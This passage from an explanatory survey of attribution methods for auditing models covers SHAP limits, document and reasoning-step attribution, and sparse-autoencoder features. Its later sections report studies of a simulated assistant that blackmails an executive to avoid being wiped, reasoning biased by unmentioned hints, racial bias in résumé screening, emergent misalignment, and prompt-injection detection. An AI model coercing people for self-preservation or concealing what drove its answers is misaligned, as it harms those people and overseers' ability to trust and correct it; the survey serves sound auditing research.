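Comparing the lender's model f with a second model, g(x) = x/3, shows why the theorem holds. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 3, so every complete method assigns x a share of +1 in both. But at x = 3, f is falling and g is rising. Suppose a reader who sees "+1" answers "falling" with probability p. The reader is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities sum to 1 for any p.

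The general proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours near x. It keeps the model unchanged in that neighbourhood and changes it elsewhere so that the output at the baseline produces the desired share. This works because a complete share depends on the baseline output, and the baseline can be far from x. The gradient has no baseline, so it avoids this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient detects sensitivity perfectly in a small enough neighbourhood, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the neighbourhood is.

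Under the theorem, without further assumptions about the model, no rule for reading the direction from SHAP scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip. This does not mean that SHAP gets the direction wrong half the time. To estimate how common errors are, the paper also averages over a family of very simple models. One case is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between ½ and 1, the share and the slope have opposite signs 29 to 31 per cent of the time.

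Hidde Fokkema and colleagues proved a related theorem, discussed by Bilodeau and colleagues, about points where the right advice changes direction. The lender's function has such a point at x = 2, where an applicant just below it should borrow more and one just above it should borrow less. Scores that vary continuously with the input cannot change abruptly, so they fail to give the right advice somewhere nearby.

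### Eight datasets and a direct test

Attribution might work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image collections. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether the attribution scores could predict both which direction of change gave the higher output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

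SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, probably because the networks trained on them were fairly simple. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods were close to chance.

The paper's remedy is to query the model directly. To test whether a feature matters, the auditor picks n random values of it within a range δ, runs the model on each, and flags the feature if the output ever changes. There are no false alarms. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the auditor wants to detect a change of size ε, then the test succeeds with probability

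$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, a 5 per cent range and a 1 per cent change to detect, five queries detect the change 92 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that the change does not peak at the edge of the range. Five evenly spaced queries that include the edge would always detect it. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a 90 per cent chance of detection takes about 22,000 queries, which the paper rounds to 20,000.

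### What the theorem leaves standing

Defenders of complete methods can reply that these methods were not designed for the task the theorem considers. Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide an output among the input features, and a correct division need not predict the effect of a further change to an input. Koenen and Wright similarly argue that gradients are the wrong benchmark for methods that aim to break down an output. In the lender's case, +1 correctly accounts for how an applicant with 3,000 dollars of debt scored one point more than an applicant with none.

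This reply justifies the methods but not a common use of them. The clinical-trial study in the first section showed that researchers read shares as predictions about what would happen if something changed.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where all these methods reveal the slopes exactly, so an auditor who knows that the model is linear can use any of them. Weaker restrictions on the model may not be enough. For example, the impossibility still holds when there is a cap on how steep the model can be.

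Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the criticism to other methods, including the gradient. They count an explanation as informative only if the models consistent with both the prediction and the explanation are, as a class, less able to fit random labels than the models consistent with the prediction alone. The ability to fit random labels is a standard measure of complexity. By this test, gradients are uninformative if all we know is that the model is differentiable, and SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP values when the tree is shallow.

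The proof that the gradient works perfectly in a small enough neighbourhood still holds, but that neighbourhood can be too small to be useful. Adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000x) to the lender's score would change each person's score by at most 0.01 points. Yet the slopes around x = 3 would range from −11 to 9, and any one of them would be almost useless for estimating the effect of repaying 500 dollars.

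Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless for audits unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region. This fairly describes what an auditor can prove from the explanation alone, but it is too strong as a description of practice, since gradients beat chance in several of the tables above.

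### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a share. The share for the applicant who owes 3,000 dollars is +1 when the baseline is someone with no debt, and −1 when it is someone who owes 2,000 dollars and has the top score. If SHAP's background data consist of applicants whose debts are spread evenly between 0 and 4,000 dollars, their average score is 1 and the share is 0. All three shares are correct, but each compares the applicant with a different baseline.

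Koenen and Wright show the same effect in a neural network trained on simulated data. One feature averaged 2 and added its own value to the outcome. Integrated Gradients gave it an average share of about 2 when the baseline was zero. When the baseline was the feature's mean, the shares centred on zero, because they measured how far each case was from the average.

SHAP also requires choosing how to fill in missing features that are correlated with the remaining ones. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes two rules. Observational removal fills in values that typically accompany those of the remaining features, while interventional removal draws values from the data regardless of the remaining features.

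Their example is a model that uses only x1, in a dataset where x1 and x2 are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average is ½, which leaves ½ to divide between the two features. Under observational removal, each feature gets ¼ because knowing either one reveals the other, even though the model never uses x2. Under interventional removal, x1 gets the whole ½ and x2 gets 0.

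A second model outputs the average of x1 and x2, and both rules give its features ¼ each. The observational shares are therefore the same for a model that uses x2 and one that does not; only the interventional shares differ. Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional removal is right for explaining a model, because the inputs cause its output. The drawback is that this method runs the model on combinations such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data and on which a trained model may behave oddly.

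Many papers call the interventional rule "marginal" because it draws the missing values from their marginal distribution. This use of the word is unrelated to the marginal question, and both rules produce shares.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, want every study to report five choices behind its attribution scores: the rule for missing features, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the kind of random changes that a method such as LIME makes, and the rule for passing credit back through a network.

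### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

The rule for passing credit back matters most in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works back through the network from the output score to the input, dividing each unit's credit among the units that fed it. The total should stay the same at every layer, so the final scores are shares of the output. LRP needs only one backward pass, while occlusion, which language researchers usually call leave-one-out, needs a separate run for every word.

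In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked whether LRP can stand in for leave-one-out, which needs more computation. They begin with the product x1·x2·x3 at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. A common LRP rule splits credit equally between two multiplied quantities. Under this rule, the inputs score 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x1·(x2·x3). The scores therefore depend on how the programmer grouped the multiplication, even though the function is the same.

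Leave-one-out gives 24 for each input, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. These effects sum to 72, so no method that divides 24 among the inputs could match them. Integrated Gradients and Shapley's average both give 8 to each input, so the inputs are still tied.

The researchers then compared methods on BERT, a language model older and much smaller than today's, using short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They tested two versions of LRP. AttnLRP passes credit through the attention weights, while CP-LRP treats those weights as fixed. The table gives each method's correlation with leave-one-out and a removal score, which measures how much better the model maintains its output when the lowest-ranked words are removed first rather than the highest-ranked.

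| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Neither version of LRP is a good substitute for leave-one-out, especially on long reviews. But on those reviews, both have about twice leave-one-out's removal score. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting each word alone, while the removal score comes from deleting many words in turn. A long review probably repeats its verdict, so no single word matters much. In that case, even the exact effects of deleting single words are a poor guide to the effect of deleting many.

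*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports a result that fits this pattern. When the researchers masked genes in order of their scores, LRP did better than the other methods on every model of gene activity tested. LRP may therefore be useful for finding a group of influential features, but an auditor who wants to know the effect of one word should delete that word.

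Integrated Gradients did badly on both measures, so the difference in what the two methods estimate does not fully explain its low correlation with leave-one-out. These results come from one small model, and masking words may produce text unlike the model's training data.

### Testing for a forbidden or spurious feature

An auditor may need to know whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex, or whether a medical model relies on a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. As with the causes of an incident, a zero share or removal effect does not show that the model ignores the feature. For the applicant with 4,000 dollars of debt, the debt's share and removal effect are both zero, but changing the debt to 3,800 dollars raises the score by 0.2.

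The auditor should change the feature directly, trying several values on many real inputs. If the feature is a watermark, all its pixels should change together, since the model may respond to the pattern but not to any single pixel. The auditor should also repeat the test with related features altered, since one of them may compensate when the tested feature changes.

A model can also discriminate without using a protected characteristic as an input. Suppose x2 in the example from Janzing and colleagues is a protected characteristic and x1 is a postcode that tracks it perfectly. The model doesn't use x2, so changing x2 has no effect on the output, yet the two groups always get different outputs. To find this, the auditor has to compare outputs between the groups and then test the postcode's effect on them.

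Ranking features by SHAP is a weak way to find such proxies. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that when two features are interchangeable, retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse their order. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In a credit model, income might be the top factor after one training run and the ratio of debt to income after the next. (The paper also misreports the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties.)

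The instability matters less for an audit of one fixed model, because the ranking may describe that model correctly. But the finding may not apply to the next version, so the auditor should repeat the test after retraining. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models, which makes interchangeable features tie. The average describes the training procedure and could hide which feature the deployed model uses.

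### Telling a person what would alter a decision

Suppose the lender approves any score of at least 1.5, which means debts between 1,500 and 2,500 dollars. The applicant who owes 3,000 dollars scores 1 and is refused. It would be correct to tell them that their borrowing added a point, but if they took this as advice to borrow more, they would move further from approval. The gradient shows that owing less would raise the score, but finding out that repaying 500 dollars is enough requires running the model on other amounts.

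The applicant who owes 4,000 dollars needs to know how much to repay, as well as which direction to change the debt. Repaying 1,000 dollars would leave the score too low, and repaying 3,000 would overshoot the range for approval. The smallest repayment that would lead to approval is 1,500 dollars.

A statement of this kind is a counterfactual explanation. Günther and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which gives the smallest change that reverses the decision, from a weak version, which gives a change that reverses it but may not be the smallest. Practical algorithms usually search near the original input and return the weak version. For the first applicant, they might return a repayment of 1,000 dollars, which would reverse the decision but is twice as much as necessary.

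The advice also has to work in practice. Repaying a debt may reduce the applicant's savings, which may also be an input to the model. The lender should therefore rerun the model with every input that the repayment would alter, and check that the applicant can make the change. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods for explaining single predictions would satisfy it.

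If the successful application differs from the refused one in several ways, the applicant may ask how much each change contributed. This is a total question about the move from refusal to approval. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the difference in the model's output between the two applications among the changes, whereas ordinary SHAP compares a single application with background data. This division does not show whether one of the changes would have been enough, so the lender should also run the model with each change alone.

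## Finding which documents and reasoning steps decided a model's answer

When a language model answers a question from a set of documents, an auditor usually wants to trace the answer to a document or sentence rather than a single word. If the model wrote out its reasoning first, the auditor may also want to know which step led to the answer. The same methods work for an agent's action, such as sending an email, because the agent chooses the action by generating text.

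The documents and instructions that a model receives along with a question are its context. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) separates two meanings of "source". A corroborative source supports a statement, while a contributive source led the model to make it. If a model misreads a true sentence in its context and makes a false claim, the sentence contributed to the claim but doesn't support it. A document can also support a statement that the model would have made from its training alone. Checking whether a model's citations support its answer therefore doesn't show what influenced the answer.

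### Removing passages and fitting scores

The simplest experiment deletes one passage at a time, which is occlusion applied to passages. It needs one run for each passage. ContextCite needs fewer runs because it deletes many passages at once:

1. Make random versions of the context, keeping each source (usually a sentence) with probability ½.
2. For each version, compute the probability p that the model would write the original answer.
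3. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the sources present, and use each source's weight as its score.

With vᵢ equal to 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is not, the fitted model is

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The left side is the logit of the probability, which is easier to fit because it has no upper or lower limit. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k·log(d). In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough.

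Each weight estimates the average effect of adding a source to a random selection of the others. If the sources interact, the weight can differ from both the removal effect and the share.

In tests on two small models, removing ContextCite's top sentences lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing the other methods' top choices. When a document contained a prompt injection, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95 per cent of the time. It may work less well if an attacker repeats the instruction in several documents, for reasons the next example explains.

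*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which reduces the number of model runs by scoring large passages first and splitting only the top ones into smaller pieces. MExGen can compute scores with leave-one-out, a version of SHAP or a fitted linear model called C-LIME. C-LIME removes only a few pieces at a time, so its scores describe small departures from the actual context and fit the marginal question better than ContextCite's do. Leave-one-out did almost as well as the other two.

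Asking the model which passages mattered takes even less computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared such rankings with MExGen's by removing the top-ranked text and measuring how much the output changed. On one set of news articles, DeepSeek-V3's own rankings scored 10.5 and MExGen's C-LIME scored 12.7. On another set, the scores were closer, at 13.5 and 14.1. The test favours methods that work by removing text, and newer models may explain their answers better.

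### Re-scoring the old answer or generating a new one

ContextCite computes how probable the model's original answer would be with a different context, without generating a new answer. The alternative is to have the model answer again with the changed context and compare the two answers. As Nguyen's contracts showed, these methods answer different questions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from a document. If the auditor deletes the document and re-scores the second sentence with the first held fixed, the score may not change, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence. The document still influenced the second sentence through the first, but ContextCite would miss this. If the model instead generated a new answer without the document, it would probably write neither sentence.

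Re-scoring can also overstate a passage's effect, because deleting the passage may make the original wording less likely while the model still makes the same claim in other words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that rankings from re-scoring correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings from five measures that compare new text with the original. The five measures' rankings correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with one another. These figures come from one small summarisation model.

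An auditor who generates new answers has to decide which differences count. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) score words in a prompt by how much closer they bring new answers to a chosen target. The target can be the original answer, a reference text or a single aspect, such as a gender stereotype. A word that hardly changes the answer as a whole may still make it more stereotyped, so a bias audit should use a single aspect as the target.

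For a repair, re-scoring is a cheap way to choose which passages to test with new answers.

### Two pages with the same false claim

Suppose an assistant retrieves ten web pages about a heater and tells a customer that the manufacturer recalled it in 2019. There was no recall, but pages 3 and 7 both say there was. The auditor generates 100 new answers under each of four conditions. (The numbers are invented.)

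| Pages removed | New answers with the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Page 3 | 95% |
| Page 7 | 96% |
| Pages 3 and 7 | 2% |

The removal effects are 1 point and 0 points, so testing one page at a time would clear both. The group removal effect is 94 points. A pairwise test subtracts the two single effects from the group effect:

interaction = 94 − 1 − 0 = 93 points

A large positive result reveals redundancy. A large negative result means that the error needed both pages.

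The auditor doesn't know in advance which pair of passages to test, and d passages form d(d − 1)/2 pairs. If three passages repeat the claim, removing any two still leaves one that states it.

| Passages | Single removals | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 98 | 98 | 4,753 | 152,096 |

At 100 answers per test, checking every pair of ten pages takes 4,500 answers. Giving the model each page alone takes only ten tests, or 1,000 answers. The auditor can then remove, as a group, all the pages that produced the false claim. This works if one page is enough to produce the claim, but it misses pages that mislead the model only in combination.

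Fitted scores are positive for both pages, but they misstate the effect of removing just one. For simplicity, we can fit the scores directly to a number that is 1 if the claim appears and 0 if it doesn't. The claim always appears when page 3 is present. When page 3 is absent, it appears half the time, because page 7 is present in half of the random versions. Page 3 therefore scores 1 − ½ = ½, and so does page 7. Someone who read these scores as removal effects would wrongly expect deleting one page to halve the error rate.

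The scores also shrink as more pages repeat the claim. With m copies, each page scores (½)^(m−1), or ¼ for three copies and ⅛ for four. Every page that carries a widely repeated falsehood can therefore have a low score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside some of the random versions to check the linear model's predictions.

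Real documents often repeat the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that about a fifth of the questions sampled from a benchmark of long documents depended on a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as its source. For financial reports the figure was 54 per cent. Human reviewers found copies that the first count had missed, which suggests the overall rate is nearer a third.

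They then gave four models inputs that always contained a copy of the marked passage, and covered the marked passage itself. Between 41 and 56 per cent of the models' correct answers stayed correct after this but became wrong once every known copy was covered. These percentages are based on only 25 to 32 answers per model. In a separate test with ContextCite, a duplicated passage scored about a third as much as an unduplicated one, while all the copies together scored about as much as one unduplicated passage.

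Yuan and colleagues also tried to find the copies automatically, which avoids testing every pair. A model states the fact that the suspect passage contains, the program searches for other passages that might contain it, and the model checks each candidate. In three models, covering everything this search found reduced the share of correct answers that survived from 76–86 per cent to 32–38 per cent, while covering the copies annotators had marked reduced it to 20–24 per cent. The search found only about 55 per cent of the pages with copies, so an auditor can't rely on it to show that a claim has no other source.

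None of these tests shows which copy the model used. In the leaked customer records case, the log recorded that the agent opened the email first. A model that receives both pages in one prompt leaves no such record.

### Resampling a step in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Deleting one sentence from it is a poor test of whether that sentence affected the answer, because later sentences may already contain its result. Another method is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. This method attributes the answer to the calculation that produces a result, but can miss the earlier decision to do that calculation.

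Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resample the reasoning instead. To test a sentence S, they:

1. cut the reasoning just before S and let the model continue 100 times;
2. cut it just after S and let the model continue another 100 times;
3. discard continuations from the first set that begin with a sentence close in meaning to S;
4. compare the final answers in the two sets.

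They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\bigr]$$

If the model is right 90 per cent of the time with S and 60 per cent without it, and its wrong answer is always the same, the divergence is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. The divergence is positive whether S made the outcome more or less likely, so an auditor should also report which it was.

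This is a marginal question about one sentence, with everything after it free to change. The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten mathematics problems that it solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time. For each problem, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the answer, whereas forcing early answers had suggested that the calculations did. The pattern was similar in a second model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the influential ones, although it measured influence by how much later sentences attended to them.

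In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It calculated 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which overlooks the leading zero in the binary form of the first 6. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, fell steadily until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right at sentence 13 did not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

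Testing every sentence of an average reasoning chain takes about 14,400 continuations. The estimates are unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning from the original. The method also has the same weakness as deleting one page: if two sentences could each lead to the answer on their own, both may appear unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues say their analysis does not fully deal with this.

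*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes an approach closer to re-scoring. It fits a causal model of how each step in the existing text depends on earlier ones, and it can use tests that remove several steps together. This suits an auditor who wants to explain the reasoning the model actually wrote, whereas resampling shows how the reasoning might have gone differently.

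### Ideas that return after deletion

After a sentence is deleted from a model's reasoning, the model can write the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this with a "resilience" score. They resample from the deleted sentence and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and resample, counting the rounds until the idea stops returning. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

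The researchers applied the method to a simulated blackmail scenario adapted from Anthropic's research. An AI assistant called Alex reads company emails and learns that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 pm. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to eliminate in all four models and stopped returning after about one to four rounds. Their complete removal changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50 per cent. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. This difference was hard to see in the ordinary importance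 scores, which do not allow for ideas that return and were similar for all types of sentence.

Adding sentences gave a similar result. Inserting self-preservation statements had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, whether people had written them or the model had produced them at that point. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern also had little effect on average, but ones the model had produced itself sometimes eliminated blackmail entirely. An auditor who tests only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning has no influence.

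But inserted text sometimes has a strong effect. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested an agent on 400 choices between two actions in a simulated household. The agent chose correctly 86.5 per cent of the time when it wrote a rationale and 80.75 per cent when it had to choose without one. When its rationale was replaced with a plausible but wrong one, accuracy fell to 50.75 per cent. Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points and replacing it lowered accuracy by about 36, so an auditor has to specify which change the question is about.

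*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined reasoning in which a model swings between refusing a request and complying with it. Between 71 and 92 per cent of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the final response, and roughly three quarters came after the model's decision had settled. Of the swings that did have a significant effect, 87 to 98 per cent moved the response in the direction the text indicated. A change of mind in the text is therefore weak evidence of a change in the likely outcome, although some swings do alter it.

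### When a motive acts by other routes

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are rationalisations rather than causes of the blackmail. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that these sentences had little effect on the outcome. A sentence can report a real motive and still have little effect, because the motive may also influence the rest of the reasoning.

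Suppose an agent blackmails someone in 80 per cent of runs when it faces shutdown and in 5 per cent when it does not. The threat of shutdown leads it to write "I must survive" and also to look for leverage. If deleting that sentence reduces the rate to 79 per cent, the sentence has an effect of one percentage point, while the threat has an effect of 75. In the real scenario, deleting the sentence leaves in place the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to pursue its goals.

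Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and consider it suggestive but not definitive evidence about self-preservation. They argue that a model may need to write down its goals to reason through a complicated situation, in which case removing those statements should change its behaviour. The argument is fair, but weaker when the prompt already contains the information the model needs.

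Another of their experiments shows that a hint can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of each chain into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small steps. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 per cent less often in reasoning produced with the hint.

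They found something similar when a model screened job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name. On average, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. This estimate comes from a regression rather than resampling, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Still, it suggests that bias can act through ordinary remarks about experience or seniority, none of which would look decisive if tested alone.

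To test a motive, an auditor should therefore change the circumstances that would produce it, as well as delete the sentence that states it. In the blackmail scenario, the auditor could remove the planned shutdown and compare the rates of blackmail. The comparison would still leave some doubt about the motive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that models in the original study sometimes reasoned about their value to the company rather than their own survival. The scenario also made harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goals. An auditor could separate these explanations by adding versions in which the model can protect the company's interests without avoiding shutdown, or can avoid shutdown without harming anyone.

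## Finding which internal components produced a behaviour

Deleting a web page or a sentence of reasoning shows how a model responds to text, but not how it gets from the text to the answer. Researchers who have the model's weights can run similar tests on its internal parts.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small neural network that processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the numbers in the list. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

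Single activations rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature or latent, and people can often say what it represents. OpenAI used this technique to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o.

Researchers test components and features in three main ways:

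- **Ablation** replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average over many texts (mean ablation) or its value on an unrelated text (resample ablation).
- **Patching** copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.
- **Steering** adds a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model writes.

All three address the marginal question, since each changes something specific and measures the effect on the output.

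### A score for two million features

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tried to find the features that made two OpenAI models misbehave. Their autoencoders typically have two million features, too many to ablate one by one, so they estimated the effect of each ablation from a slope.

Let a_t be the list of activations at token t of the prompt, in a middle layer, and let d_i be the direction of feature i. The product a_t·d_i measures how far the activations point in that direction. Let ā be the average activation over many prompts. The loss L is minus the log-probability of the completion, so it rises when the completion becomes less likely. Mean ablation replaces a_t·d_i with ā·d_i, which changes the loss by

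$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} = L(\text{feature } i \text{ at its average}) - L(\text{feature } i \text{ as it was})$$

A positive result means that removing the feature makes the completion less likely.

A single backward pass through the model gives g_t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The slope along feature i is then g_t·d_i. If this slope stays constant between the actual activation and the average, the change in loss is the slope multiplied by the distance moved, (ā − a_t)·d_i. Reversing the subtraction gives the score:

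$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr) \approx (\Delta L)_{i,t}$$

This is gradient times input, with the average activation as the baseline. Suppose the slope is −0.5, the activation along the feature is 4 and the average is 1. The score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so ablating the feature should raise the loss by about 1.5, which would make the completion about 4.5 times less likely.

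The researchers average the score over the tokens of the prompt. They then compute it for a second completion of the same prompt that lacks the behaviour, and subtract. The model reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are identical in both cases and only the gradients differ:

$$\Delta\delta_{i,t} = -\bigl((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\bigr)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

The subtraction reduces the influence of anything the two completions have in common. Averaging over many pairs reduces it further.

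### One feature behind two kinds of misbehaviour

The first case study used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The training had also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions. In the second study, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and the team collected 148 pairs.

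In each study, the researchers took the 100 features with the highest attribution scores and, for comparison, the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. They then steered with every feature on both lists, subtracting it from the misaligned model or adding it to the well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions.

In both studies, the attribution list contained more features that could reduce the misbehaviour and more that could induce it, and their average effect was larger. The steering tests used new completions, so they were a check on scores computed from old ones. Anything that fine-tuning changed can produce large activation differences, whether or not it caused the behaviour.

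The same feature ranked highest for attribution in both studies. The output words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. It also induced the most misbehaviour of all the features on both lists, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent in the first study and undesirable validation by 40 per cent in the second.

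These percentages come from adding the feature to a well-behaved model. They do not mean that the feature accounts for 53 per cent of the misaligned model's behaviour, or that removing it would prevent that share.

### Features that could cause a completion and features that did

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish their attribution score from the gradient alone, which finds features that could cause a completion if someone turned them up. Attribution also requires that the features were active, so in their account it finds the ones that did cause the completion.

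Suppose feature A has a slope of −3 but is at its average level, while feature B has a slope of −0.5 and is 3 units above average. A ranks first by gradient, but its attribution is zero, while B's is 1.5. A is the better choice for steering the model towards the completion, but it cannot explain the completion because it was no more active than usual. For the same reason, the researchers recommend computing attribution on text that the model wrote itself.

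The distinction is useful, but the score isn't enough to establish that a feature "did cause" the behaviour. It estimates the effect of removing one feature while leaving the others in place, and does not divide the total loss among the features. A dictionary of two million features has far more directions than the activations have dimensions, so many of those directions must overlap. If two features point in almost the same direction, each might score 1.5 even though removing both would raise the loss by only about 1.5. If two different features are each enough to produce the behaviour, both may score close to zero.

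The estimate also fails where the slope changes between the actual activation and the average, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge. Tests of similar estimates have had mixed results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with measured effects for connections between components and found that the two were weakly related (R² = 0.27) and that the estimates tended to be too high. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that the approximation is generally good for autoencoder features but sometimes too low.

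Estimates of how one feature affects others can be much less accurate. Many autoencoders keep only the highest-scoring features at each token. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept. The usual slope-based prediction assumes that this selection stays the same. In one small model, redoing the selection cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But the corrected version was worse at predicting the model's output on a grammar task. OpenAI's score estimates a feature's effect on the loss directly, so this problem mainly affects maps of how features influence one another.

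### Backup components

Even an exact ablation can make an important component look unimportant. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for choosing "Mary". Three of them, the name movers, copy the name to the output.

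The researchers measured performance by the difference between the logits of the two names. When they ablated all the name movers, this difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began copying the name. They called the eight strongest of these heads the backup name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with slightly different settings. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. This matches the OR case, except that a backup may do almost nothing until the main component fails.

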